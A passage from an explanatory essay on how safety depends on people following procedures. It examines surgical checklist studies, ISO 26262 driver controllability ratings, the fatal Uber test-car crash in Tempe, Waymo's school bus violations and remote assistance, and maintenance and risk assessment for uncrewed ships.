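The 39% comes from a study of 25,513 adults at a university hospital in Utrecht by van Klei, Hoff and colleagues (2012). Compared with patients treated before the checklist was introduced, those with a fully completed checklist had less than half the odds of dying (odds ratio 0.44, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.70). The odds ratio was 1.09 for partly completed checklists and 1.16 for those that teams had not followed, and neither differed clearly from 1.

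These figures may not be direct evidence that the procedure works only when people follow it, because the patients who get a completed checklist may be the ones who were likely to survive anyway. In *Study*, a Reuters story carried by Fox News (2015), the researchers explained that critical patients who needed emergency surgery were less likely to have a completed checklist.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the checklist has no effect at all. A hospital does 1,000 planned operations, with a 1% risk of death, and 1,000 emergency operations, with a 5% risk. Teams complete the checklist for 60% of the planned patients and 20% of the emergencies:

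| Checklist | Planned patients | Emergency patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 600 | 200 | 6 + 10 = 16 | 2.0% |
| Not completed | 400 | 800 | 4 + 40 = 44 | 3.7% |

Patients with a completed checklist are 45% less likely to die, even though the checklist did nothing for them.

The Utrecht researchers adjusted for patients' characteristics, other illnesses and surgical specialty. The adjustment seems to have mattered a great deal, because Urbach and colleagues quote a ratio of 0.23 for completed checklists from the same study, probably the figure before adjustment. If known differences between patients account for that much of the apparent benefit, differences missing from the records could account for more. A bad outcome can also cause an incomplete checklist. When a patient collapses during surgery, the team may rush them to intensive care and skip the sign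 out.

Comparing all patients before and after the checklist was introduced avoids the question of who got a complete checklist. The death rate fell from 3.13% to 2.85%, and the odds of death fell by about 15% after adjustment. That is a much smaller benefit than an odds ratio of 0.44 would imply, and I would not credit the checklist with a larger one at a hospital like Utrecht's.

### Why so little changed in Ontario

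The four studies disagree less than their headlines suggest once the uncertainty is included. The ranges for the eight hospitals and for Norway are rough calculations from the published rates and patient numbers:

| Study | Deaths before and after | Plausible change in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, eight hospitals | 1.5% to 0.8% | 65% fewer to 17% fewer |
| van Klei and colleagues, Utrecht | 3.13% to 2.85% | 27% fewer to 2% fewer |
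| Urbach and colleagues, Ontario | 0.71% to 0.65% | 20% fewer to 3% more |
| Haugen and colleagues, Norway | 1.6% to 1.0% | 65% fewer to 10% more |

A reduction in deaths of between 17% and 20% would barely fit all four. The Ontario result rules out a reduction close to half, at least for the way hospitals there used the checklist.

Some Canadians who had helped introduce the checklist rejected the Ontario study. In a response published by Longwoods, they said that its methods and conclusions troubled them and that publishing the study might do patients a disservice.

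Of the possible explanations, poor use most directly supports the claim that a procedure works only through the people who follow it. If the checklist prevents 47% of deaths when teams use it as the eight hospitals did, Ontario's drop of about 9% would mean that teams there used it that well in only about one operation in five. This is possible, because public reporting rewards a completed form and the province required no formal team training. But deaths alone don't show whether few teams follow a good checklist or every team follows a weak one, because both can give the same product of *c* and *e*. Urbach and colleagues looked for signs of enthusiasm by comparing early and late adopters and found no real difference, although the date of adoption is a crude measure of how seriously a team takes its briefings.

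The follow-up may also have been too short for teams to learn a new routine. That would also support the claim, because the benefit would grow as people got better at the checks. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with the eight-hospital study, where data collection resumed in the first week of use and the effect was still large. Urbach and colleagues also tried longer and shorter periods and got similar results.

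Whether there were too few deaths to detect an effect depends on the size of the effect. By a simple calculation that ignores differences between hospitals, a study this large has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.61%. To detect the fall to 0.65% recorded in Ontario, it would need about 294,000 operations in each period, almost three times as many. The study could therefore have missed a modest benefit, but that possibility isn't evidence about whether the checklist depends on people's compliance.

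If earlier studies overstated the checklist's effect, the Ontario results do not support the claim. In that case, better compliance would achieve little because the checks themselves would prevent few deaths. There are good reasons to suspect some overstatement. Without a control group, researchers can mistake other improvements for the effect of the checklist. People also often perform better when they know someone is studying them, and hospitals with disappointing results are less likely to publish them. The last problem affects the Ontario study less because it included nearly every hospital in the province.

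The results most likely differ because the early effect was overstated and the checklist was used unevenly. Poor use alone could explain the difference only if real compliance in Ontario was very low, and there are no direct observations of its operating rooms to show that it was. An overstated early effect does not explain the large fall in complications in Norway, unless the changing mix of operations and the small number of specialties account for most of it.

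### What changed besides the form

Hospitals with good results did more than hand out a checklist. In the eight-hospital study, each site had a local leader and management support. The researchers told each leader where care had fallen short before the site began using the checklist. Staff adapted the list to their own routines and learned to use it through lectures, written materials or direct guidance. The central team also sent a video and visited every site.

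Three of the hospitals also changed where patients received antibiotics. Staff had often given them on the ward, where delays were common, and the checklist encouraged staff to give them in the operating room instead. This removed a cause of late doses, which a reminder alone could not do. A hospital that copied the form but kept giving antibiotics on the ward would have benefited less.

The Norwegian hospitals adapted the checklist to their own surgical care and taught it through standard lectures. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality attributed their success to this structured introduction, an approach that had improved safety culture before. But Haugen and colleagues found no improvement in safety culture when they measured it alongside the trial. Staff said the checklist helped them handle complex situations, and the researchers noticed teams pausing, introducing themselves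 and holding briefings. People can evidently change what they do in an operation without changing their general attitude to safety.

In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals used a special intervention or educational programme, so the presence of training alone does not explain why the checklist succeeded elsewhere. The content of the training may have mattered more. Urbach and colleagues note that, apart from the eight-hospital study, the studies with large effects either included extensive team training or used a much longer checklist that covered care from before surgery to discharge. This makes it impossible to tell how much of the benefit came from the 19 items. The effect of leadership cannot be isolated either, because all eight hospitals had a local leader and none could serve as a comparison.

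Recent work has not resolved this. *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery*, a narrative review, links checklists to fewer complications and deaths in many specialties, but it is still limited by the weaknesses of the studies it reviews. Krstulović, Hrgović and colleagues (2025), in *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use*, studied how to get staff at a public hospital in Croatia to use the checklist. They compared compliance before and after their interventions, so, as in the first checklist study, it is hard to separate the effect of the interventions from that of other changes at the hospital.

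## Automated cars: the driver as a mitigation

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of car electronics, sets easier requirements for a part if drivers can cope when it fails. Car makers therefore have to rate the driver as a mitigation in advance, whereas a hospital can adopt a checklist without first deciding how much risk it will remove. A car that drives itself can't rely on this mitigation.

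### How the standard gives drivers credit

Shastry (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment in Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, explains the method. Engineers rate each dangerous fault on three scales:

- Severity, from S0 to S3, is how badly the fault could hurt someone. S3 means life-threatening injuries that the person may not survive.
- Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the fault matters.
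- Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how easily the driver or other people nearby could avert the harm. C1 means easily, and C3 means with difficulty or not at all.

Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, where D demands the most careful engineering. QM means that ordinary quality management is enough. These are the levels for faults of the highest severity, S3:

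| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

In the standard's table, the level depends on the sum of the severity, exposure and controllability numbers. A total of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, so one step of controllability counts as much as one step of severity or exposure. Shastry writes the level as severity × exposure × controllability, but multiplying the numbers does not reproduce the table. S3, E4 and C1 multiply to 12 and give level B, while S2, E3 and C2 also multiply to 12 but give level A.

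An engineer might rate a loss of power assistance for the brakes S3 and E4, because someone could die and drivers brake on every trip. If almost any driver can still stop by pressing the pedal harder, controllability is C1 and the level is B. If nobody is there to press the pedal and the car has no other way to make up for the lost assistance, the same fault is C3 and the level is D.

Meeting level D instead of level B is expensive. At level B, the standard's target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 10 million hours. At level D, it is less than one in 100 million hours, and the design must cover at least 99% of the single faults that could be dangerous, up from 90% at level B.

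Under the standard's guidance, C1 means that at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, and C2 means at least 90%. In the notation used for the hospital robot, C1 corresponds to a *c* × *e* of at least 0.99. The fuel companies claimed only 0.9 for an operator answering an alarm. The higher figure assumes that the driver is actually driving. In that case it may be reasonable for brakes, because the driver already has a foot on the pedal and can feel that something is wrong.

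If a driver averts 99% of the harm from failures, removing the driver makes each failure a hundred times as dangerous, but the hardware target becomes only ten times as strict. The rest of the improvement has to come from more rigorous design and testing, and it is hard to say how much they achieve.

### Duties that nobody wrote down

Many companies build automated vehicles by adding a computer and sensors to an ordinary car. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, warn that the ordinary car's safety argument may already contain a human driver. Philip Koopman is an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years. He and his colleagues list things that the original designers expected a driver to do, including:

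- keep control after a tyre bursts;
- plan a path when debris has wrecked the windscreen;
- pump the brakes by hand when the anti-lock system gives up on a slippery road;
- bring the car to a stop by starlight after the headlights fail.

The hospital's "step aside" rule was listed in the hazard table, but these duties may appear only in a supplier's private analysis, as the reason a part has level B instead of D. A company that adds the automation without seeing that analysis has to guess which duties the automation must perform.

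Koopman, Kane and Black recommend obtaining the assumptions or working them out from the design. If neither is possible, the company should analyse how each part of the base vehicle could fail and treat defects reported in similar production cars as credible. These defects include unintended acceleration and a drivetrain that indicates the opposite of the car's direction of travel, which an analyst might dismiss as far-fetched if it had not already happened.

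The table of mitigations in Gleirscher and Kugele's *From Hazard Analysis to Hazard Mitigation Planning* (2018) has columns for the vehicle, the driver and the road environment. The driver shuts the car down after a subsystem fault and brakes or steers to avoid an unexpected obstacle. A fully automated car has to do both itself.

The simplest replacement for the controllability rating is to rate every fault C3. Shastry objects that this would make manufacturers over-design parts and could raise costs substantially. He proposes replacing controllability with a "risk mitigation factor" based on how quickly the car must reach a safe state after a fault and how much the risk rises in the meantime. The factor ranges from M0, for faults that leave the most time, to M3, for faults that leave the least.

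Suppose the brake assistance fails and the car has 1.5 seconds to start slowing before a collision becomes unavoidable. If the car takes 0.2 seconds to detect the fault and 0.4 seconds to switch to a second brake circuit, it has 0.9 seconds to spare. If the second circuit needs 2 seconds to build up pressure, it is too slow to mitigate this fault, however reliable it is.

A time limit is easier to test than a driver's attention. However, the proposal leaves designers to estimate the limits from statistics or experience, and a fast reaction helps only if it works. If a backup brake is used to justify a lower level for the main brake, engineers must show that the backup is good enough to justify it. Rating everything C3 is crude, but it avoids giving credit for a backup that has not yet been shown to work.

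Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that a safety case normally also relies on the driver to keep the car within the conditions the case covers, such as dry roads or a particular city. Without a driver, the car itself must refuse to start a trip outside those conditions. It must also respond safely if a sudden storm or a closed road takes it outside them during the trip.

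### The death in Tempe

Companies that test automated cars on public roads usually keep a person at the wheel as a safeguard. On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars, a modified Volvo XC90, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was 9.58 at night, and the road was dry and had street lighting. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

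| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car detected Herzberg |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object |
| 1.2 seconds | It recognised that a collision was imminent but held back its braking |
| 0.2 seconds | It began to slow down and sounded an alarm |
| After impact | The operator braked |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But each time the software reclassified her, it stopped using her previous positions to predict her path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. Smart Cities Dive, a news site, reported that the software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

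Uber's engineers added the one-second delay, which they called "action suppression", to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. An emergency brake that keeps going off for no reason is a nuisance, like the pond robot's whiskers, and people find ways to stop it.

After the delay, the software braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed the car gently and alerted the operator. Uber used hard braking to reduce the likelihood of a collision but not its consequences.

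A rough calculation shows how much difference braking could have made. At about 43 mph, or 19 metres per second, the car was 23 metres from Herzberg with 1.2 seconds to go. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, and at that rate the car would have needed about 26 metres to stop. Braking at that rate from that moment would still have cut the impact speed from the actual 39 mph to roughly 15 mph, and the energy of the impact to about a seventh. This is optimistic, because real brakes take a moment to reach full force, but even a much smaller reduction might have saved her life.

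The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever the computer was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with this system active, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 tests, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*. The NTSB's chairman told a Senate committee that disabling the system had removed a layer of redundancy.

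The only mitigation left was the operator's written duty to watch the road, and she was watching a video on her phone. Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, while other companies, including Cruise, used two. The remaining operator also had to mark events of interest for engineers to review. A second person would probably have noticed a colleague watching a video, though they might not have spotted Herzberg any sooner.

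The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators and its lack of an adequate way to address their "automation complacency".

### Automation complacency

In *Death By Uber 3*, an analysis of the crash, the consultant Green defines automation complacency as the loss of vigilance and slower response of people who passively monitor a reliable system. He considers it inevitable and says that Uber cut the number of operators despite warnings from some employees. He also criticises the Tempe police for judging the operator by data on people driving conventional cars. A driver who is steering gets constant reminders to look at the road, but an operator watching a computer steer may have nothing to do for hours.

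The effect is awkward for anyone testing a car, because improving the software can make the operator worse. In this invented example, the operator becomes less attentive as failures become rarer:

| Software failures per 10,000 miles | Share the operator misses | Unhandled failures per 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 20% | 2 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 |

The car is most dangerous in the middle row, where the software fails a tenth as often as in the first row, which is too rarely to keep the operator alert. A company that estimated the operator's reliability during early testing and assumed it would stay the same would expect 0.1 unhandled failures in that row instead of 2.

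Complacency does not fully explain or excuse playing a video at the wheel, since most operators whose attention drifts do not go that far. But a safety case has to be based on what operators will do over thousands of uneventful hours, and an instruction to stay alert does not help them do it. A camera that detects when they look away, shorter shifts, or a second person might help.

Uber made both kinds of change after the crash. It put two people back in the car and monitored the operators more closely. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on while the computer drove, removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard to soften a collision it could no longer avoid. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact.

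That claim is encouraging but limited, because engineers who know exactly how a crash happened can usually write software that avoids it. The stronger improvement was probably the simplest one, leaving the Volvo's automatic braking on. It doesn't depend on Uber's software or the operator's attention, though it could still fail in the same conditions as the car's other sensors.

### Teaching a car to stop for a school bus

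Once the operator leaves the car, the computer has to follow every traffic rule itself. Drivers throughout the United States must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, with some exceptions for traffic on the other side of a divided road. A learner can understand this rule easily, but Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* shows why it is harder for a machine. The car must stay stopped while the stop sign is extended from the bus, but should ignore the sign when it is folded against the bus. A crossing guard may hold a stop sign out or let it hang by their side, and a child may have one printed on a backpack.

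*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, uses to approve new software. One is compliance with the rules of the road. Staff identify the rules that apply and turn them into testable requirements. They set minimum scores for groups of test scenarios, and for the rules they consider most important, they compare the predicted rate of violations with a target. Engineers can therefore specify and measure *c* for a machine before the car goes on the road.

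Waymo's cars nevertheless drove past stopped school buses. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video showed one of the cars driving around a bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes between the start of the school year and late November. In December, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars. The remedy was a software update that Waymo had already sent to its fleet in November, and the cars stayed in service.

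The problem continued after the update. The Austin district said that five of the 19 passes came after Waymo had told it about software changes. It asked the company to stop operating near schools when children were arriving or leaving, but Waymo did not agree. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. Koopman cites a March 2026 article in WIRED about a school district that had tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for its buses.

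Koopman speculates that the way companies train their software may be partly responsible. In end-to-end machine learning, one large model learns to turn camera images and other sensor data into driving decisions. The model has no separate line of code for school buses that engineers could correct, and it may be hard to find training examples that change one faulty behavior. Waymo has not confirmed this explanation.

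We can't calculate *c* from the count of 19, because nobody has published how many stopped buses the cars met. If they met 2,000, they obeyed the rule 99% of the time. Human drivers often pass school buses illegally too, so Waymo's cars may have been better than average. But every car with the same software may make the same mistake in the same situation, while a human driver's bad habit affects only one car. A successful correction also reaches all the cars within days, faster than human drivers could be retrained.

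A machine can also break a rule because someone designed it to. Koopman and Widen mention a recall of a driving automation system that its manufacturer had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Testing the software against its specification would not have revealed a fault, because the specification was wrong.

### Seat belts, airbags and softer collisions

Everything above except the late braking in Tempe concerns likelihood, but cars also provide some of the best evidence that reducing consequences saves lives. In 2015, NHTSA estimated that safety equipment had saved about 613,000 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts accounted for more than half of them, about 330,000, and frontal airbags for about 43,000. Most of the remaining equipment, such as collapsible steering columns and stronger door locks, also protects people once a crash has begun.

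The estimate covers equipment in vehicles and leaves out crash barriers, better junctions and drink-driving laws, so it does not prove that reducing consequences saves more lives on the roads than preventing crashes.

Airbags have saved fewer lives than seat belts, partly because they arrived much later and partly because they protect people in fewer kinds of crash. The usual preference for devices over procedures would favor the airbag, because it needs no action, while a belt works only if someone fastens it.

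Seat belts show how much *c* can change. NHTSA estimates that a lap and shoulder belt reduces the risk of death in the front seat of a car by about 45%. In the early 1980s, about 14% of Americans wore belts, so belts would have prevented roughly 0.14 × 0.45 = 6% of deaths. Use has since risen to about 91%, which would prevent about 41%. The belt changed little over that time, but states passed belt laws, police enforced them, and cars began to chime when people had not buckled up.

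The 41% figure is too high, because people who crash are less likely to wear belts. About half of the car occupants who die in crashes are unbelted. If belts prevent 45% of deaths among people who wear them, then only about 65% of the people in potentially fatal crashes were wearing one, and belts prevent about 29% of the deaths overall. As with the hospital robot, compliance matters most at the moment of failure, and here it is far below average at that moment.

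Airbags also depend partly on how people behave. Early designs killed nearly 300 people in the United States, many of them children or adults without belts who were too close when the bag inflated. In a driverless taxi, nobody in the front seat will insist that the children buckle up. The car can be designed not to leave until the belts are buckled, but a passenger can still fasten a belt behind their back.

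Neither device does anything for a pedestrian like Herzberg. For people outside the car, the main ways to reduce the consequences are a softer front and a lower impact speed. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car that could swerve or drift as well as brake when a truck blocked its way at a T-junction. They tried 1,165 combinations of speed and time to collision on a dry road:

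| Measure | Braking only | Evasive steering |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 45% | 81% |
| Mean residual impact speed | 18.9 km/h | 9.0 km/h |

The lower mean speed probably comes mostly from avoiding collisions altogether, rather than from reducing their consequence. Arab and colleagues describe the speeds as results across all the simulations. If each avoided collision counts as zero, the collisions that still happened had a mean speed of about 34 km/h with braking and 47 km/h with steering. These collisions were fewer but worse, because they were the hardest to avoid.

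The car could soften the collision but not avoid it in only 22 of the 1,165 combinations (1.9%), and it could do neither in about 18%. Arab and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the junction, where stopping and steering around the truck are about equally difficult. Evasive steering in this test therefore mainly reduces the likelihood of a collision.

The simulation also assumes that the car has correctly identified the truck and the road around it, and that identification failed in Tempe. Steering avoided no collisions where the gap was too narrow. With one second to react on very slippery roads, neither braking nor steering could avoid a collision. The work is a preprint about one junction, and the simulation included no pedestrians on the pavement that a swerving car might cross.

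### The people who answer when the car needs help

Driverless taxis still depend on people working in an office. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains that Waymo's remote assistants can give the car information and direction, but do not drive it. The computer performs the whole driving task, and Waymo's safety case does not rely on a person to take over. The 2025 paper on Waymo's approval criteria classes remote assistance as an operational part of the service, along with roadside help and maintenance.

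Koopman thinks this understates their importance. If a car is unsure whether a traffic light is red and an assistant gives the wrong answer, the car may have no way to discover the mistake before it enters the junction. He argues that remote assistants are safety-critical and that relying on them requires four things:

1. The car knows when to ask for help.
2. The assistant understands the situation, including what happened before the call.
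3. The assistant has enough time and control to solve the problem.
4. The assistant's own mistakes are rare enough.

Suppose a car asks for help in 90% of the situations where it needs to, and each of the other three conditions holds 98% of the time. The arrangement then works in 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 85%, of those situations. Better training for the assistants could raise this to 90% at most. Getting the car to ask for help is also the hardest condition to meet, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

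Remote help is too slow for an emergency. Koopman says a remote assistant may need tens of seconds to understand the situation, and a car at 30 mph travels about 270 metres in 20 seconds. The car must therefore be able to reach a safe state alone and request advice afterwards.

Stopping is the usual safe state, but it is not always safe for other people. Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's fire department recorded 74 incidents of driverless taxis interfering with its work, some involving cars that had stopped because they could not handle the situation. In one crash, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi, which braked hard but hit the person. The taxi then lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging them underneath. Pulling over after a crash is normally a sensible way to limit further harm, but a human driver would have known to check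 where the pedestrian was first.

In a large fleet, many cars may also need help at once. If 1,000 taxis each make two one-minute calls during a 20-hour day, fewer than two assistants are busy on average. But if a power cut turns off the traffic lights and every car calls within ten minutes, the company needs 100 assistants. Koopman urges companies to plan for such surges, and an average response time in a safety case would give little information about them.

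Senior staff at Waymo weigh the results of the twelve criteria together when deciding whether to approve a release because, according to Favarò and colleagues, a fully quantitative total of the risks is not currently possible. They can also limit how many miles the fleet drives, introduce new software gradually or keep the cars out of dense fog. The paper does not include the targets, so an outsider can see what Waymo measures but not what result would stop a release.

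The crash record is much easier to examine, and so far it is good. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) reports 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than expected from human drivers in the same areas, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's later figures, which cover 127 million miles up to September 2025, put the reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths at 91%. The researchers work for Waymo, but the crash reports behind the comparison are public, and a difference this large is unlikely to come entirely from the choice of benchmark.

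Death rates are harder to compare because deaths are so rare. The recent US rate is about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death, and more if any occurred.

The results describe cars and remote assistants working together, so they do not show how safe the cars would be if nobody answered their calls. They are also consistent with the school bus violations, because a fleet can injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still have a fault that endangers children at a particular kind of stop. Favarò and colleagues argue more generally that a safety case needs both overall crash rates and evidence of acceptable behaviour in individual situations.

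## Uncrewed ships: replacing the crew's repair and emergency work

A ship's crew spends only a small part of its time navigating. Eriksen's doctoral thesis at the University of Southern Denmark, *Autonomous Ships from the Perspective of Operation and Maintenance* (2021), records how the crews of four ships divided their working hours. Navigation took between 12% and 17% of the hours on each ship. On the three larger ships, maintenance took about half of the hours not spent on catering or passenger service. A company that wants to run a cargo ship with nobody on board therefore has to replace much more than the crew's navigation.

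### What disappears with the crew

Some of the crew's safety work follows written procedures, such as fire drills and maintenance schedules. Much of it consists of noticing that something is wrong and deciding what to do about it. With a fire, flood or grounding as the accident, the work falls into these classes:

| What the crew does | What it reduces | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Notices fuel dripping near a hot pipe | Likelihood | Cameras and leak sensors |
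| Repairs a failed pump while the spare runs | Likelihood | More spare pumps, with repairs in port |
| Restores power when the ship is drifting | Likelihood | Automatic restart |
| Puts out a fire | Consequence | Fixed extinguishing systems |
| Plugs a leak | Consequence | Remotely controlled valves and pumps |

A fire at sea can't kill anyone on board an uncrewed cargo ship, and the ship doesn't need lifeboats. But a ship that burns or sinks can still pollute the sea or endanger other vessels, and nobody is on board to limit the damage. Someone may also have to board the disabled ship to salvage it, and Eriksen notes that salvage work has killed people. An uncrewed passenger ferry still needs a way to evacuate its passengers.

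### Near misses that the crew caught

Accident reports contain little information about accidents that crews prevented, so Eriksen examined 7,205 near-miss reports from one company's 28 cargo ships. Most described minor matters or missing safety equipment, but 481 described an event that could have become a serious accident if nobody had stopped it. The reports cover a total of 126.9 years of ship operation, so each ship averaged about four such events a year.

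| | Fire | Flooding | Contact with a ship, structure or seabed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 481 events | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Caused by human error | 45% | 29% | 42% |
| Discovered by a person | 94% | 77% | 91% |
| Harder to stop without a crew | 49% | 43% | 1% |
| Possible to contain but not repair without a crew | 49% | 56% | 3% |

The last two rows leave out 65 events involving equipment such as ovens and tumble dryers, which an uncrewed ship would not use at sea. For the rest, Eriksen assumed that the uncrewed ship had the same machinery as a crewed one, plus cameras and remote controls. A rough calculation from these figures gives about one event per ship per year that would be harder to stop without a crew.

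Automation in the open sea could prevent few contact events, because 92% of them happened in port, at anchor or during manoeuvring, when Eriksen assumes that the ship would have people on board or someone controlling it remotely. Fire is the most worrying category because a smoke detector reacts once something is burning, whereas the crew usually found the leak or the overheated part before that.

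These results probably make the crew look somewhat better than they are. The crew wrote the reports, so faults that a person noticed may be more likely to appear in them than faults that set off an alarm. People may also be more willing to report broken equipment than their own mistakes. Eriksen alone judged which events would be harder to stop, although he knew one of the ships and had worked with similar machinery. He also concedes that a purpose-built uncrewed ship would have more sensors and spare equipment than he assumed in his comparison.

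### How much a spare pump helps

When a machine breaks at sea, the engineers on an ordinary ship usually repair it. An uncrewed ship has to wait until it reaches port, which may take two weeks. Eriksen, Utne and Lützen studied this problem in the cooling system of a ship's main engine. With maintenance in port but no repairs at sea, the crewed and uncrewed ships had almost the same risk. Once they included repairs at sea, the risk fell to an acceptable level on the crewed ship but not on the uncrewed one. For the lubricating oil cooler, eight of the ten ways it could fail still had a high risk on a 14-day voyage.

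The researchers could reduce the uncrewed ship's risk by giving it a double-walled cooler, a duplicate valve and a third pump. However, the same changes would make a crewed ship at least as safe, so the researchers found no scenario in which the uncrewed ship had the lower risk.

In a separate case study, Eriksen and Lützen calculated how much spare pumps help. They took their failure rate from a database of offshore equipment, which recorded 524 critical pump failures in 8.67 million hours of operation, or about one every 16,500 hours. If a ship has one pump and spends half the year at sea, the pump has a 23% chance of failing in a year.

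With a second pump on standby, the system stops only if both fail on the same voyage. If a pump fails λ times a day and the voyage lasts *t* days, the chance of both failing is about (λ*t*)²/2. The number of voyages a ship makes in a year is proportional to 1/*t*, so the yearly chance of losing both pumps is proportional to *t*. On a crewed ship, voyage length matters much less because an engineer can repair the first pump while the second runs.

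This calculation assumes that the pumps fail independently. Eriksen and Lützen repeated it on the assumption that 1% of failures disable every pump at once:

| Pumps and voyage length | Yearly chance of failure if all failures are independent | Yearly chance if 1% disable every pump |
|---|---|---|
| Two pumps, one day | 0.02% | 0.28% |
| Two pumps, 14 days | 0.26% | 0.53% |
| Three pumps, 14 days | 0.0018% | 0.26% |

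If all failures are independent, the third pump reduces the risk on long voyages by a factor of more than 100. If the pumps share 1% of failures, it only halves the risk, and a fourth or fifth pump would barely reduce it further. A fleet of 100 ships with three pumps each would then lose all the pumps on one ship about every four years. The engine also needs fuel and lubrication systems, and each of those can fail.

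The 1% is an assumption, since Eriksen and Lützen found no data on how often such failures happen. They cite a suggestion that the share could be as high as 10%, which would raise the minimum to about 2.6% a year. The database also leaves out most failures of very new and very old pumps, so the real rate is probably higher.

Spare machinery also adds maintenance work. Using 26,433 maintenance jobs from five ships, Eriksen and Lützen estimated that removing the crew's living quarters and related equipment would cut maintenance by 18%, but the duplicate engine and steering gear would add 14%. If the ship kept enough facilities for a repair team to live on board, the saving would be only 10%, and total maintenance would rise by 4%. Technicians would have to do most of this work in port, where they could still make mistakes that cause a failure at sea.

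### How RBAT rates the risk

The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) hired DNV, a company that sets technical standards for ships and inspects them, to develop a Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS). EMSA's *Framework for Generic Risk Assessment Tool for MASS Concepts* (2020) describes an early version that multiplied how often a function fails by the chance that recovery fails and by the severity of the worst outcome.

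A year later, in EMSA's *Specific MASS Concepts & Risk Evaluation Technique Proposed for Testing the RBAT* (2021), DNV had abandoned this formula. It expected software to cause many of the failures, and it considered the probability of software failures inherently difficult to predict. Engineers can record how often pumps fail across thousands of similar pumps, but a software fault may do nothing for years and then cause a failure every time a particular situation arises. DNV therefore combined the severity of the worst outcome with a rating of how effective the mitigations are.

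EMSA's *Testing of RBAT on Specific Cases of MASS Concepts* (2022) sets out the method in five parts:

1. Analysts divide the ship's voyage into phases, operations and functions. They record whether a person or software performs each action and who supervises it.
2. They identify how each action could fail and rate the worst foreseeable outcome, assuming that no mitigation works. The ratings cover harm to people, the environment and the ship, as well as delays.
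3. They list what could stop the failure from becoming an accident and judge how effective these mitigations would be in that situation.
4. They combine severity and effectiveness into a level of risk.
5. If the risk is too high, they propose further measures.

A mitigation in RBAT acts after something has gone wrong but before the accident. In the 2021 version, a mitigation was independent if it did not depend on whatever caused the failure. The 2022 definition also requires that no other mitigation in the same scenario interferes with it. This is useful because two mitigations can be independent of the original fault but still depend on each other, as the alarms and the people answering them did at some fuel depots.

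A remote operator can count as a mitigation if they can notice and correct the failure. The analysts record whether the failure gives a warning, whether the operator is supervising actively or passively, and what could hinder the response. They also consider how many ships need attention at once. One of the three invented test cases has ten small passenger ferries and four operators who work in two shifts. With two operators on duty, each would supervise five ferries.

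DNV tested RBAT in workshops with its own experts, who concluded that it could identify the main problems with autonomous ships but needed changes to distinguish better between levels of risk. The tests show that trained people can use the method, but they do not show that its ratings match how often real ships have accidents. EMSA has since published a revised description of the method, so some details may have changed.

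### A blackout on a car ferry

One of the test cases is a 144-metre ferry that carries up to 600 passengers across a Norwegian fjord. It keeps a crew on the bridge and deck, but the chief engineer works in a control centre on land. Two engineers take turns supervising the machinery of three ferries, with one on duty at a time.

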